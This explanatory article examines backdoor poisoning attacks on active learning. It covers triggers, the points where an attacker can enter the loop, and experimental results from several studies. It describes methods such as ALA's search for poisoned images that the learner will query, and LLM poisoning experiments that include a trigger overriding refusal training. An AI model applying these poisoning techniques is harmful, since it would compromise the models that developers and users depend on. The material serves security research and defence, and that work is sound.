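# Backdoor attacks in active learning: small training sets, repeated querying and human annotation as security risks

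## What are active learning and backdoor attacks, and where can an attacker enter the loop?

Active learning is a way to train a machine-learning model when labels are expensive. The developer trains a first model on a small labelled sample, then uses it to select the unlabelled examples likely to improve it most. People label only those examples, and the developer retrains the model on the enlarged set. A backdoor attack sabotages a model, usually through its training data. The attacker plants examples that carry a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trained model then gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears and behaves normally otherwise.

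Researchers have studied backdoors extensively in ordinary deep learning, where the developer has a large labelled dataset from the start. They have studied them much less in active learning, as Mendez (2025) points out in *Backdoor Attacks in Active Learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In active learning, the training set grows gradually, and a model selects each new example before an annotator labels it.

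### How the loop works

Labels cost time, and for some tasks a great deal of it. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking the phonemes in one minute of speech takes nearly seven hours. Mendez gives a figure of more than 90 minutes for labelling a single street photograph pixel by pixel. Active learning spends that effort selectively, and a full run goes like this:

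1. People label a small seed set.
2. The developer trains a first model on it.
3. The model makes a prediction for every example in the pool, the large store of unlabelled data, and a query strategy turns each prediction into a score. (Many papers call the query strategy an acquisition function.)
4. The top-scoring examples leave the pool as the queried batch.
5. Annotators label the batch. They may be specialists, crowd workers, the staff of an outside supplier or, in some pipelines, another model.
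6. The batch joins the labelled set and the developer retrains the model, either from scratch or from the parameters of the previous cycle.
7. Ranking, querying, labelling and retraining repeat until a stopping rule ends the run.

Some stopping rules end an active learning run when the model's confidence levels off. Settles writes from experience that money or some other outside limit usually ends the run sooner.

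Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. In a toy problem that Settles describes, with 400 points drawn from two overlapping clouds, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached 70 per cent accuracy and one trained on 30 actively chosen labels reached 90 per cent. The actively chosen points lay near the boundary between the clouds, where labels helped more than they would have on points that were easy to classify. On a real task, telling baseball postings from hockey postings, the gap after 30 labels was smaller, with 81 per cent accuracy for active learning and 73 per cent for random selection.

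Experiments with neural networks are larger. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mendez began with 1,200 labelled images and a pool of 47,400, and in her larger runs queried 1,500 images a cycle for 15 cycles. A simple network trained on the seed set alone reached 88 per cent accuracy on MNIST, but only 39 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Early rankings can therefore come from a model that misclassifies most images.

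Developers also use the loop to keep a finished model up to date. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this use, in which a model already performs well, new data arrive that differ from its training data, and the loop picks the new examples that people should label. New data from outside routinely enter the pool, which helps an attacker who has no access inside the company.

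Some early active learners generated their own queries instead of drawing them from real data. Settles describes an experiment with handwritten characters in which many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol, so people could not sensibly label them. Drawing queries from real data avoids that problem but exposes the learner to attack by whoever supplies the data.

The steps above describe pool-based querying, which IEEE's *Active learning* calls the most common arrangement in practice. In stream-based querying, examples arrive one at a time and the learner immediately decides whether to send each for labelling, typically by checking whether its uncertainty about the example passes a threshold. An attacker's poisoned example has to score higher than most others in a pool to be selected, because only a limited number are sent for labelling. In a stream with a fixed threshold,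 it only has to pass that threshold, regardless of how other examples score.

### How the learner measures uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling, the usual query strategy, picks the examples on which the model is least sure. A classifier gives every class a probability, written P(y | x) for class y and example x, and the probabilities add up to 1. Let y₁ be the most probable class and y₂ the runner-up. Three formulas are in common use:

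- Least confidence is 1 − P(y₁ | x), and the learner picks the example with the highest value.
- Margin is P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x), and the learner picks the example with the lowest value.
- Entropy is −Σᵢ P(yᵢ | x) log P(yᵢ | x), summed over all classes, and the learner picks the example with the highest value.

Least confidence depends only on the probability of the most likely class, and margin depends on the two highest probabilities. Entropy depends on the whole distribution. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and greatest when every class is equally likely.

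Suppose a model has to classify three images as cat, dog or fox, and can request a label for only one of them. The entropies below use natural logarithms, so the maximum for three classes is about 1.10.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Second | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.52 | **0.02** | 0.88 |
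| Third | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | **0.64** | 0.03 | **1.10** |

Margin sampling selects the second image, where cat and dog have almost equal probabilities and fox is very unlikely. Least confidence and entropy select the third, where the probabilities are nearly equal across all three classes. None of the three formulas selects the first.

With only two classes, the formulas agree because each favours the example whose probability is nearest to 0.5. With more classes, they can favour different examples, and Settles reports that comparisons of their usefulness have given mixed results. The choice of formula matters to an attacker who wants the learner to select a particular image. Under margin, the attacker only needs to make the top two classes about equally probable, whereas high entropy requires spreading the probability over many classes.

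None of the three formulas measures how typical an example is of the data. Settles (2009), in an earlier edition of *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the example of a point that lies exactly on the model's decision boundary but far from all the other data. Uncertainty sampling would query it, although its label would reveal little about the other data. One remedy is to multiply the uncertainty score by the example's average similarity to the rest of the pool. Without such a correction, an odd-looking input is not ranked lower and may even be ranked higher.

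Diversity-based strategies choose varied examples so that the labelled set covers the whole range of the data. One method groups the pool into clusters and takes representative examples from each. Hybrid strategies select for both diversity and uncertainty.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker might want a traffic-sign classifier to read stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small white square in the bottom-right corner of the image, and a target class, here "speed limit". The attacker then adds images with both the square and the label "speed limit" to the training set. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. Because the square always appears with the same label, it is an easy feature to exploit, and the model learns to link the two. When the attacker later shows the deployed classifier a stop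 sign with the square on it, the classifier labels it "speed limit".

The simplest trigger in Mendez's experiments was a white 3×3-pixel square. Less noticeable triggers include faint noise, a slight warping of the image and a weak wave pattern laid over all of it.

A developer who tests the sign classifier in the usual way will find nothing wrong with it. The usual test measures clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which here is a white square in the corner of the image. There are also so few poisoned examples that they hardly affect what the model learns about ordinary signs. Mendez found that her attacks left clean accuracy largely unchanged. Zhi and colleagues trained a second model on the same data without the poison and saw no significant difference between the two models' accuracy curves.

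The backdoor would show up in the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Only someone who knows the trigger can measure this rate directly. The rate also needs a baseline. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor scores about 10 per cent if the tester leaves images of the target class in the test, because it classifies those images correctly.

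Poisoned images may have false or correct labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the square to stop signs and changes their labels to "speed limit". Anyone who looks at an image and its label together can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the square only to genuine speed-limit signs and leaves their labels unchanged. If the trigger is faint enough, even a careful inspector will find nothing wrong. However, the model can already recognise these signs by their ordinary features, so using the square improves its predictions less, and it may learn a weaker link between the square and the label.

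Who can attack an active learning system depends largely on whether the attack needs incorrect labels. If an outsider slips images into the pool, annotators choose the labels, and a competent annotator will label a stop sign "stop" even if there is a white square in the corner. The outsider therefore needs an attack that works with correct labels, known as a clean-label attack. A dishonest annotator, or an intruder who can edit the files after labelling, is not limited to correct labels.

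### Where the attacker can get in

The loop offers five places to interfere.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | Must the learner still select the poisoned example? | Labels open to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | The first labelled data, as an insider or as the supplier of the dataset | No, all of it goes into training | Clean or dirty |
| Pool before the query | Some of the unlabelled data, for instance through uploads or a data feed | Yes | Clean, unless annotators err |
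| Label during annotation | An annotator's account, a labelling firm or a labelling model | Yes, since annotators see only queried examples | Dirty |
| Queried batch after annotation | The labelled files in storage or on their way to training | No, selection is over | Clean or dirty |
| Pretrained model | The parameters from which training starts, or the data behind them | No, the loop needs no poisoned example | Not applicable |

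The seed set looks like an attractive target because the model trains on all of it from the first cycle. Zhi and colleagues argue that poisoning the initial training data typically takes insider access, whereas outsiders can more easily reach newly arriving data. This argument is convincing for a company's private records but less so for a seed set downloaded from a public repository. Mendez mentions compromised open-source datasets as a recognised risk.

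An annotator who can change labels but not images cannot add a trigger such as a white square. The annotator must either rely on an accomplice to get triggered images into the pool or choose a trigger that already occurs in the data, such as a common sticker, and mislabel the images that contain it.

A developer cannot find a backdoor in a pretrained model by checking the data they collect and label. The same model may also rank the examples in the first cycle, which would give its maker some influence over which ones enter the labelled set. The backdoor may not survive the retraining that follows.

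Researchers distinguish two kinds of attack on the data by their timing. Pre-query poisoning alters examples before the learner chooses, so the learner may pass them over. Post-query poisoning alters examples the learner has already chosen, so the model is certain to train on them. The selection rate, the share of poisoned pool examples that the learner picks for labelling, matters only for pre-query poisoning.

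The timing of the attack also changes what a poisoning percentage means. Mendez calculates it over the whole pool for pre-query attacks and over the queried batch for post-query attacks. On her MNIST split, 1 per cent of the pool is 474 images, all planted at the start, while 1 per cent of a 1,500-image batch is 15 images, or 225 over 15 cycles. If the learner picked poisoned and clean images at the same rate, it would query about 47 per cent of the 474 over those cycles, which is also 225, so both attacks would put the same amount of poison into training. In a pre-query attack, the learner will query fewer than 225 poisoned images if the trigger lowers the model's uncertainty, and more if the trigger raises it.

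Post-query poisoning is convenient for experiments because it doesn't depend on the learner selecting poisoned samples, which is partly why Mendez used it for most of hers. She concedes that real attackers usually have no control over the queried samples. Assuming that they do is more reasonable when a company outsources its labelling or data collection, or when an intruder reaches the files of trusted specialists after they have labelled the data. Even then, a clean-label attacker can add the trigger only to queried images of the target class, and a batch may contain few of them.

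### What the attacker knows about the model

Researchers distinguish three levels of access to the model, which is separate from access to the data. At the highest level, a white-box attacker can see everything, including the model's parameters and the gradients that training uses to adjust them. ALA, Zhi and colleagues' attack, assumes this access and the ability to alter some new examples before they enter the pool. At the lowest level, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's structure or training and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs.

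Grey-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, and its definition varies between studies. Mendez uses the term for an attacker who knows the model's structure and how it is trained but lacks full access to its parameters. Elsewhere, it describes an attacker who does not know the structure but can submit an input and read the probability that the model gives to each class. Mendez notes that the grey-box attacker in Double-Cross, a pre-query attack by an outsider, also knows the query strategy.

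A pre-query attacker wants to predict how uncertain the model will be about a poisoned image. An attacker who can read the class probabilities can calculate this from the formulas above. One who knows the model's structure but not its parameters would have to train a substitute model and hope that it is uncertain about the same images. A post-query attacker doesn't need to predict uncertainty, because the learner has already chosen which images to query.

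### Four properties that may matter

In Mendez's view, four properties of active learning leave it open to backdoors: small training sets, the choice of examples by uncertainty, repeated retraining and human participation. This is a premise of her thesis more than a finding, because her experiments compare attacks, datasets and models within active learning and include no conventionally trained model as a control.

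Each property could also work against the attacker. A handful of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of a small labelled set, but a small set also has room for fewer of them. Uncertainty sampling may select odd-looking inputs, but it would pass over a poisoned image whose trigger makes the model more confident. Each retraining cycle gives the attacker another opportunity, though newly labelled clean data may dilute the backdoor. While an attacker can deceive, bribe or replace annotators, they also look at the queried examples one by one, which hardly anyone does with a dataset of a million images.

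## Does a small labelled set make a backdoor easier to plant?

Fifty poisoned images are 5 per cent of a labelled set of 1,000 and 0.1 per cent of a set of 50,000. The larger share may not help the attacker, because a backdoor may need a fixed number of poisoned examples regardless of the set's size. If it needs 50, the attacker has to plant 50 in either set, and the small set makes the attack no easier.

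The answer also depends on whether the attacker is limited to a share of the images or to a fixed number of labels. An outsider who supplies 1 per cent of all the images gets about 10 of them into a set of 1,000 and about 500 into a set of 50,000. If the backdoor needs 50 poisoned images, this attacker succeeds only against the large set. A dishonest annotator who can falsify 50 labels before anyone notices has enough for either set.

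### Number and share

Whether a small labelled set makes a backdoor easier to plant depends partly on the length of training. If a training set of N examples contains k poisoned ones and the developer makes E passes through the set, the model processes a poisoned example k × E times. With ten passes, 50 poisoned images are processed 500 times in total whether N is 1,000 or 50,000, so this total depends on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the set.

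A developer might instead fix T, the total number of examples the model processes, counting repeats. The model then makes T/N passes through the set and processes poisoned examples T × k/N times, in proportion to their share of the set. If T is 500,000, that is 25,000 times for the small set and 500 for the large one. However, repeating the same 50 images strengthens the backdoor less than using new poisoned images would, because the model can memorise the images without learning the trigger.

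The largest experiments on the number and share of poisoned examples used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish, so that a backdoored model would produce gibberish after the trigger.

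A hundred poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, although they made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The larger models also trained on more text, which could have hidden an effect of dataset size. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and attack success remained similar.

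Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are closer in size to an active learning run. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. The added clean data consisted of harmless instructions, which are unlikely to make a model unlearn its response to the trigger.

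The model needed to see somewhat more poisoned examples when they made up a large part of a training batch, the group of examples it processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates to form. This would slightly hinder an attacker who crowds poison into a small set. At a share of 5 per cent, though, a batch of 32 contains only one or two poisoned examples, far below the densities at which the researchers saw the effect.

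*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in image models that learn which inputs belong together. In its experiments, 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in training sets of 50,000 and 3 million, although their share fell from 0.6 to 0.01 per cent. With 75 poisoned examples, the attack remained effective in sets of up to a million but weakened at two and three million. Adding clean data can therefore weaken an attack that uses few poisoned examples, but here it did so only in sets far larger than those in a typical active learning run.

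The number of poisoned examples required also differs between attacks and models. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reran published attacks under common conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* With 800 poisoned images, one backdoor attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time against the older type of network used in its original evaluation, but as little as 18 per cent of the time against the more common ResNet-18. They also argue that the percentage of data poisoned is a poor basis for comparing studies, because an attack's success at a fixed percentage can depend strongly on dataset size.

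Small training sets are open to attack even without active learning. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) reports an attack on a face classifier with 4,921 training images. Thirty poisoned images, 0.61 per cent of the set, gave an attack success rate of 95.4 per cent. Both the number and the share of poisoned images were small, so their effects can't be separated from this result alone.

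On this evidence, having few labels does not by itself reduce the number of poisoned examples that an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues argue that larger datasets are easier to poison, because they give attackers more places to insert material while the amount needed hardly changes. By the same reasoning, a small labelled set from a few well-controlled sources gives attackers fewer opportunities to insert poisoned examples.

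### What happened in active learning

Mendez provides the most direct evidence from active learning. In her first experiment, she attacked classifiers for MNIST's digits, CIFAR-10's colour photographs and GTSRB's 39,209 traffic-sign photographs, which fall into 43 classes. For each dataset she trained a small convolutional network with about half a million parameters, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million and an Inception-v3 with about 22 million. All three detect local patterns in an image, but the two larger ones have many more layers.

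The seed set contained about 2 per cent of each dataset, or 785 images for GTSRB and 1,200 for each of the others. Each query selected the 500, 1,000 or 1,500 images on which the model's predictions were least confident, and the software supplied the true labels in place of human annotators. Mendez then put a trigger on 1 or 5 per cent of the queried batch, gave those images false labels, and trained the model for five passes before the next query. She ran each setting for up to 15 cycles with each of five random seeds.

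These were dirty-label, post-query attacks. The final attack success rates below are averages over three triggers, from the runs with the most poison, in which the attacker altered 5 per cent of each 1,500-image batch. The columns show whether she poisoned the queried images that the model had classified most confidently, a random selection of them, or those it had classified least confidently.

| Dataset | Model | Most confident | Random | Least confident |
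|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small network | 99% | **100%** | 98% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | **97%** | 91% | 19% |
| MNIST | Inception-v3 | **90%** | 69% | 84% |
| GTSRB | Small network | 95% | **96%** | 95% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | **95%** | 79% | 45% |
| GTSRB | Inception-v3 | 55% | 65% | **72%** |
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | **90%** | 73% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | **81%** | 19% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | **92%** | 65% | 54% |

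With 1 per cent of the same batches poisoned, the results differed more between datasets. Attacks on the small network averaged 96 per cent on MNIST, 84 per cent on GTSRB and 16 per cent on CIFAR-10. Mendez attributes this order to the complexity of the images, since digits have few features that compete with a trigger, whereas photographs of objects vary in texture, colour and background. ResNet-18 was harder to attack, with averages of 32, 26 and 11 per cent on the same three datasets. She suggests that a few poisoned images take longer to change the behaviour of a model with so many parameters.

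Inception-v3 does not fit her conclusion that simpler models are more vulnerable. With 1 per cent poison, its attack success rate averaged 64 per cent on CIFAR-10, four times the small network's rate. The amount of poison also had oddly little effect, as a fifteenfold increase from the smallest amount to the largest raised its average success on CIFAR-10 only from 67 to 70 per cent. Inception-v3 began these runs with an accuracy of 14 per cent, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so it may have assigned many images to the target class with or without a trigger. Measuring the attack success rate on an unpoisoned Inception-v3 would show whether it did.

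Trigger size mattered most when little of the data was poisoned. Against ResNet-18 on MNIST, again with 1 per cent of each 1,500-image batch poisoned, a 3×3-pixel white square succeeded 18 per cent of the time and a 6×6 square 67 per cent. Mendez concludes that size matters more than pattern, but pattern seems to have mattered more in her traffic-sign tests. Against Inception-v3, the 6×6 square succeeded 25 per cent of the time, while a 4×4 checkerboard, which covers less than half the area, succeeded 84 per cent of the time. This may be because signs contain many plain white areas, which are harder to confuse with a checkerboard than with a white square.

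### Five poisoned images, or seventy-five?

Mendez writes in the thesis that "just 5 poisoned samples" gave an attack success rate of about 90 per cent for the small network on MNIST, compared with about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Taken literally, this would make an active learner far easier to attack than the language and image models discussed above.

The figure of 5 is almost certainly the number of poisoned images per cycle. The accompanying plot shows success after the fifteenth cycle for about 5 to 75 poisoned images. That range matches her settings for a single cycle, which run from 1 per cent of a 500-image batch (5 images) to 5 per cent of a 1,500-image batch (75 images). The final success rates for 5 images a cycle, 89 per cent on MNIST and 8 per cent on CIFAR-10, also match the claim. Over 15 cycles, the attacker would have planted 75 images in the smallest setting and 1,125 in the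 largest.

The same conversion from percentages to image counts applies to the abstract, where Mendez reports attack success above 95 per cent on MNIST with 1 per cent of the data poisoned. Her tables show average success at that level for batches of 1,000 and 1,500, which means 150 or 225 poisoned images by the end. Fewer may have been enough in some runs. In one setting with the small network, the attack reached 100 per cent success by the fourth cycle, when the attacker would have planted between 20 and 300 images, depending on the batch size and poisoning rate.

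The labelled sets did not stay small either. If every queried batch stays in the labelled set, as in the usual loop, the MNIST set grows to 8,700 labels after 15 batches of 500 and to 23,700 after 15 batches of 1,500. The larger figure is nearly half of the images available to the learner. The largest GTSRB runs labelled 73 per cent of the available images. A real developer who could label that many images would have much less reason to use active learning.

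Her tables do allow a rough check of whether the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the labelled set. Tripling the batch from 500 to 1,500 at a fixed poisoning percentage triples the number and barely changes the share. The small network's average success rose from 65 to 84 per cent on GTSRB with 1 per cent poisoned, and from 36 to 65 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent poisoned. This suggests that number matters more, but larger batches also lengthen training, because each of the five passes covers more images. Separating the effects of number and share would require two settings with the same number of poisoned images and different shares, and the final results include no such pair.

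Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. With ResNet-18 on MNIST and randomly chosen images, success fell from 77 to 29 per cent when the number of poisoned images doubled from 75 to 150. The tables give averages without the spread between seeds, so it is hard to know how far to trust any single figure.

### Why confidently classified images worked best

Poisoning the most confidently classified images gave clearly the best result in six of the nine combinations in the table. Poisoning the least confidently classified ones gave the worst result in seven, although the gaps were tiny for the small network on MNIST and GTSRB. Mendez ranked confidence relative to the rest of the batch, and the learner had queried all these images because it was unsure of them.

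Her explanation is that a model learns and retains the images it classifies confidently more firmly than ambiguous ones, so they carry a trigger more reliably. The false labels could also explain the result. Training a classifier usually means reducing the loss −log P(y | x), where y is the label in the training set. Suppose two stop signs both carry the trigger and the false label "speed limit". If the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.01 for the first sign and 0.40 for the second, the losses are 4.6 and 0.9.

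The second sign already looks somewhat like a speed-limit sign to the model, so the model can fit the false label by slightly shifting the ordinary boundary between the classes. Nothing in the first sign's ordinary appearance supports the label, so the trigger is the easiest feature for the model to use, and the large loss pushes the model strongly towards using it.

Research on ordinary training offers partial support. In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied which CIFAR-10 images work best for dirty-label poisoning. They favoured images that a pretrained network represents almost identically with and without the trigger. These are hard cases because they look like their true class but carry another class's label. The 500 images with the most similar representations worked better than the 500 with the least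 similar, but worse than 500 random ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Drawing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar worked better than random selection. They also cite earlier selection methods that matched random poisoning with 47 to 75 per cent as many images. An attacker who has to find suitable images in a queried batch of 500 has far fewer to choose from.

Strong carriers may be easier to detect. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, found that randomly chosen poisoned images tend to form a separate cluster in a model's internal representation, which many detectors use to find them. The images most typical of their true class were farthest from the target class. The researchers therefore poisoned images for which a substitute model gave the true class and the target class nearly equal probabilities,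 and these blended in better with the target class. Mendez measured stealth only by the loss of clean accuracy, so her ranking doesn't measure how well images would escape a detector.

The ranking may also reverse when the labels are correct. Li and colleagues describe an earlier clean-label method for two-class tasks that puts triggers on the images hardest to classify, so the network has to rely on the trigger to get them right. The method works less well with false labels and many classes. An insider who can falsify labels would therefore want to poison different images from an outsider who cannot.

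### When there are only a few images per class

Very small training sets can protect against standard attacks. Few-shot learning adapts a pretrained model to new classes using a handful of labelled examples of each. In *Does Few-Shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried four dirty-label and two clean-label attacks on tasks with five classes and five images per class. One poisoned image per class is 20 per cent of such a set, but none of the six attacks achieved a high attack success rate while preserving clean accuracy.

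Liu and colleagues blame overfitting, in which a model fits the details of a few examples instead of learning anything more general. With little poison, the model fitted the ordinary features of the images and did not learn the trigger. With more poison, it fitted the trigger but became worse at classifying clean images, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. The pretrained model represented triggered and clean images very similarly, and such a small number of examples could not teach it to separate them. The clean-label attacks could use only the five images of the target class.

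The tampering was also easy to see. Someone looking through 25 images is likely to notice a wrong label or the same odd pattern on several pictures. A large share of poisoned examples makes the attack easier to detect, because the victim finds one after checking only a few.

Liu and colleagues designed an attack for these conditions that did succeed. They first computed a trigger that changes the pretrained model's representation of an image as much as possible, so that the model could learn the difference from a few examples. They then added imperceptible changes to the training images, rather than the trigger itself, to move images of the target class towards the trigger's representation and images of other classes away from it. They assumed the attacker had access to the victim's pretrained model and could alter every training image, which is far more control than altering 1 or 5 per cent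 of a batch gives.

The seed sets in the Delft thesis lie between these extremes, averaging 120 images per class for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 18 for GTSRB. But Mendez left them clean. The first poisoned images were added with the first queried batch, when the labelled set had grown to at least 1,285 images for GTSRB and 1,700 for the other datasets.

### What a fair comparison would need

Few experiments are relevant to small labelled sets in active learning. Mendez starts with few labels but does not test a passively trained model, whose labelled examples are chosen at random. Liu and colleagues start with far fewer labels but do not use active learning. Zhi and colleagues report attack success of up to 94 per cent with poisoning budgets of 0.5 to 1.0 per cent, but they attack a model that already performs well and is adapting to new data. Their result shows that a small poisoning budget can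 be enough in active learning, but not whether a small starting set contributed.

A fair test would train one model by active learning and another on the same number of labelled examples chosen at random. Both would have the same architecture, number of training steps and number of poisoned images. Poisoning the images after selection would ensure that both models had the same number of them, so any difference in attack success would come from the examples the learner chose. Mendez's set-up would need little more than a second run that chooses examples at random instead of ranking them by uncertainty.

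To test the effect of size, an experimenter would instead keep 50 poisoned images and increase the labelled set from 1,000 to 50,000, once with a fixed number of passes over the data and once with a fixed number of training steps. If the attack's success rate fell only with fixed steps, the small set would be easier to backdoor because training repeats the same poisoned images more often, and a developer could reduce the risk by training for fewer passes. If it fell in both cases, the larger share of poisoned images in the small set would itself be helping the attacker.

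## Can an attacker make the learner choose poisoned examples?

If the learner picks images at random and the developer labels a tenth of the pool, about nine in ten poisoned images never reach the model, and the attacker can only compensate by planting more. Uncertainty sampling gives the attacker a better option because it ranks images by a fixed formula. Anyone who can calculate an image's score in advance can keep altering the image until it ranks near the top.

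Security researchers raised this problem years before ALA. Uncertainty sampling queries examples close to the model's decision boundary, so an attacker who knows where the boundary lies can place poisoned examples there. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, says that this "plays right into the adversary's hands".

One early attack targeted a simple classifier with two classes and two input features. In each cycle, the attacker added one example near the boundary, chosen to do the most damage once labelled. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that this attacker knew far too much, including the exact classifier after every cycle and the true distribution of the data, which even the developer doesn't know. The attack also seemed to need annotators who mislabelled the planted examples. Miller and colleagues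 showed that an attacker could lower accuracy even when annotators labelled the examples correctly, but that a learner was much harder to attack if it did not always query the most uncertain example.

Those attacks only made a classifier less accurate. A backdoor attacker has a further difficulty because the planted images must carry a trigger, which changes their scores.

### How ALA gets its images chosen

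ALA is designed around that difficulty. Zhi and colleagues start with a trained model that has to adapt to images unlike those it learned from. To imitate this change on CIFAR-10, they distorted each of the dataset's 10,000 test images with a common type of corruption, such as blur or fog, at one of five strengths. If the model still classified the image correctly, they tried again until it failed, so the pool contained only images the model got wrong.

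The learner queried 1 per cent of the pool in each of ten cycles, which is 100 images a cycle and 1,000 in all. After each query, training continued from the parameters of the previous cycle. The attacker had to prepare the poisoned images before the first query, in these steps:

1. Rank the new images by the entropy of the model's predictions.
2. Go down the ranking, identifying images by eye, until enough of them belong to the target class.
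3. Make many altered copies of each of these images by adding noise, blurring them or changing their brightness and contrast.
4. Add the trigger to every copy and calculate the model's entropy for each.
5. Keep the copy with the highest entropy, remove its trigger and use it as the starting point for the next round of copies.
6. After the last round, put the best triggered copy of each image into the pool.

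In step 4, the attacker measures the model's uncertainty with the trigger already on the image. Adding the trigger afterwards might make the model more confident about the image, and the learner would then not choose it. This happened in one experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing. The attacker chose the most uncertain images of the target class and added a small patch to each without further search. Under entropy sampling, the learner chose none of them in the first cycle and only 2 per cent by the end, compared with 13 per cent under random choice.

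The search in steps 3 to 5 needs only the class probabilities, although Zhi and colleagues assume full white-box access. An attacker with a ready-made trigger could therefore run the search on any model that returns probabilities. Preparing 50 images, with 100 copies of each per round for 15 rounds, would take about 75,000 predictions. A company might notice these if they all went through its public service.

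The attacker also has to label images. With ten equally common classes, they would have to look through about 500 images to find 50 of the target class. That is half as many as the developer's annotators label in the whole run, although checking for a single class is quicker than full labelling. Zhi and colleagues also let the attacker rank the entire pool, although their stated assumptions allow access to only some of the new images. An outsider limited to their own uploads would have fewer uncertain images to choose from.

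### Results on CIFAR-10

The more successful of the two triggers was a wave pattern laid over the whole image. The table below gives results for CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, or 0.5 per cent of the pool. The figures are averages over attacks on each of the ten classes, and each selection rate covers all ten cycles.

| Query strategy | Selected, no search | Selected, 15 rounds of search | Attack success, no search | Attack success, 15 rounds of search |
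|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

Under entropy sampling, starting from images the model was already uncertain about raised the selection rate to more than three times the random level, and the search then tripled that rate. Most of the benefit came in the first five rounds, which brought the selection rate to 75.9 per cent and attack success to 43.6 per cent. Ten more rounds raised the selection rate to 89.4 per cent but barely changed attack success.

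A model without a backdoor would score about 10 per cent on this measure, so the 16.4 per cent under random choice indicates a weak backdoor at best, while 43.7 per cent clearly indicates a real one. An attacker who can choose the target class can also exceed the average success rate. With 1 per cent of the pool poisoned, attack success exceeded 50 per cent for more than half of the CIFAR-10 classes and 70 per cent for some.

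Zhi and colleagues' headline attack success rate of 94 per cent comes from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, with the wave trigger and 1 per cent of the pool poisoned. In the same setting, random selection gave 84.4 per cent, although only 11 per cent of the poisoned images reached training. The wave is so easy to learn on SVHN that the attacker hardly needs to influence selection. CIFAR-10 provides better evidence that the query strategy matters, because attack success there was low without it.

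The SVHN results are also noisy. With 0.5 per cent of the pool poisoned, attack success under random choice was 74, 51, 66 and 65 per cent after 0, 5, 10 and 15 rounds of search. The search does not affect which images a random learner picks, so differences of this size probably come mostly from chance. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures stayed between 14.6 and 17.7 per cent, so the gap there between entropy and random choice is much too large to be noise.

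### How much poison gets into the training data

Selection rates don't directly measure how much of the training data is poisoned. If *p* is the poisoned share of the pool, *b* is the share of the pool that the learner queries and *s* is the selection rate, then the poisoned share of the queried images is *s* × *p* / *b*.

In the CIFAR-10 attack on entropy sampling, 0.5 per cent of the pool is poisoned (*p*), and the learner selects 89.4 per cent of the poisoned examples (*s*). The first batch is 1 per cent of the pool (*b*), so poison makes up 0.894 × 0.005 / 0.01, or about 45 per cent, of that batch. Over the full run, *b* rises to 10 per cent and the poisoned share falls to about 4.5 per cent. Random choice selects 8.6 per cent of the poisoned examples, which gives a share of about 0.4 per cent over the full run.

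Entropy sampling selected about 45 poisoned images, and random sampling selected about 4. For random sampling to select 45, the attacker would have to plant roughly 520, more than half of the target-class images in the pool. With ALA, the attacker therefore needs only about a tenth as many poisoned images. This is consistent with the evidence that a backdoor depends largely on how many poisoned examples reach training.

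The learner chose 45 of the roughly 50 poisoned images in the first cycle and none of the rest afterwards. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the first round of retraining moves the decision boundaries, so images tuned to the old model no longer score as uncertain under the new one. They conclude that an attacker who can act only once must get as many images as possible into the first batch. This requires access to the model only once, before the first query.

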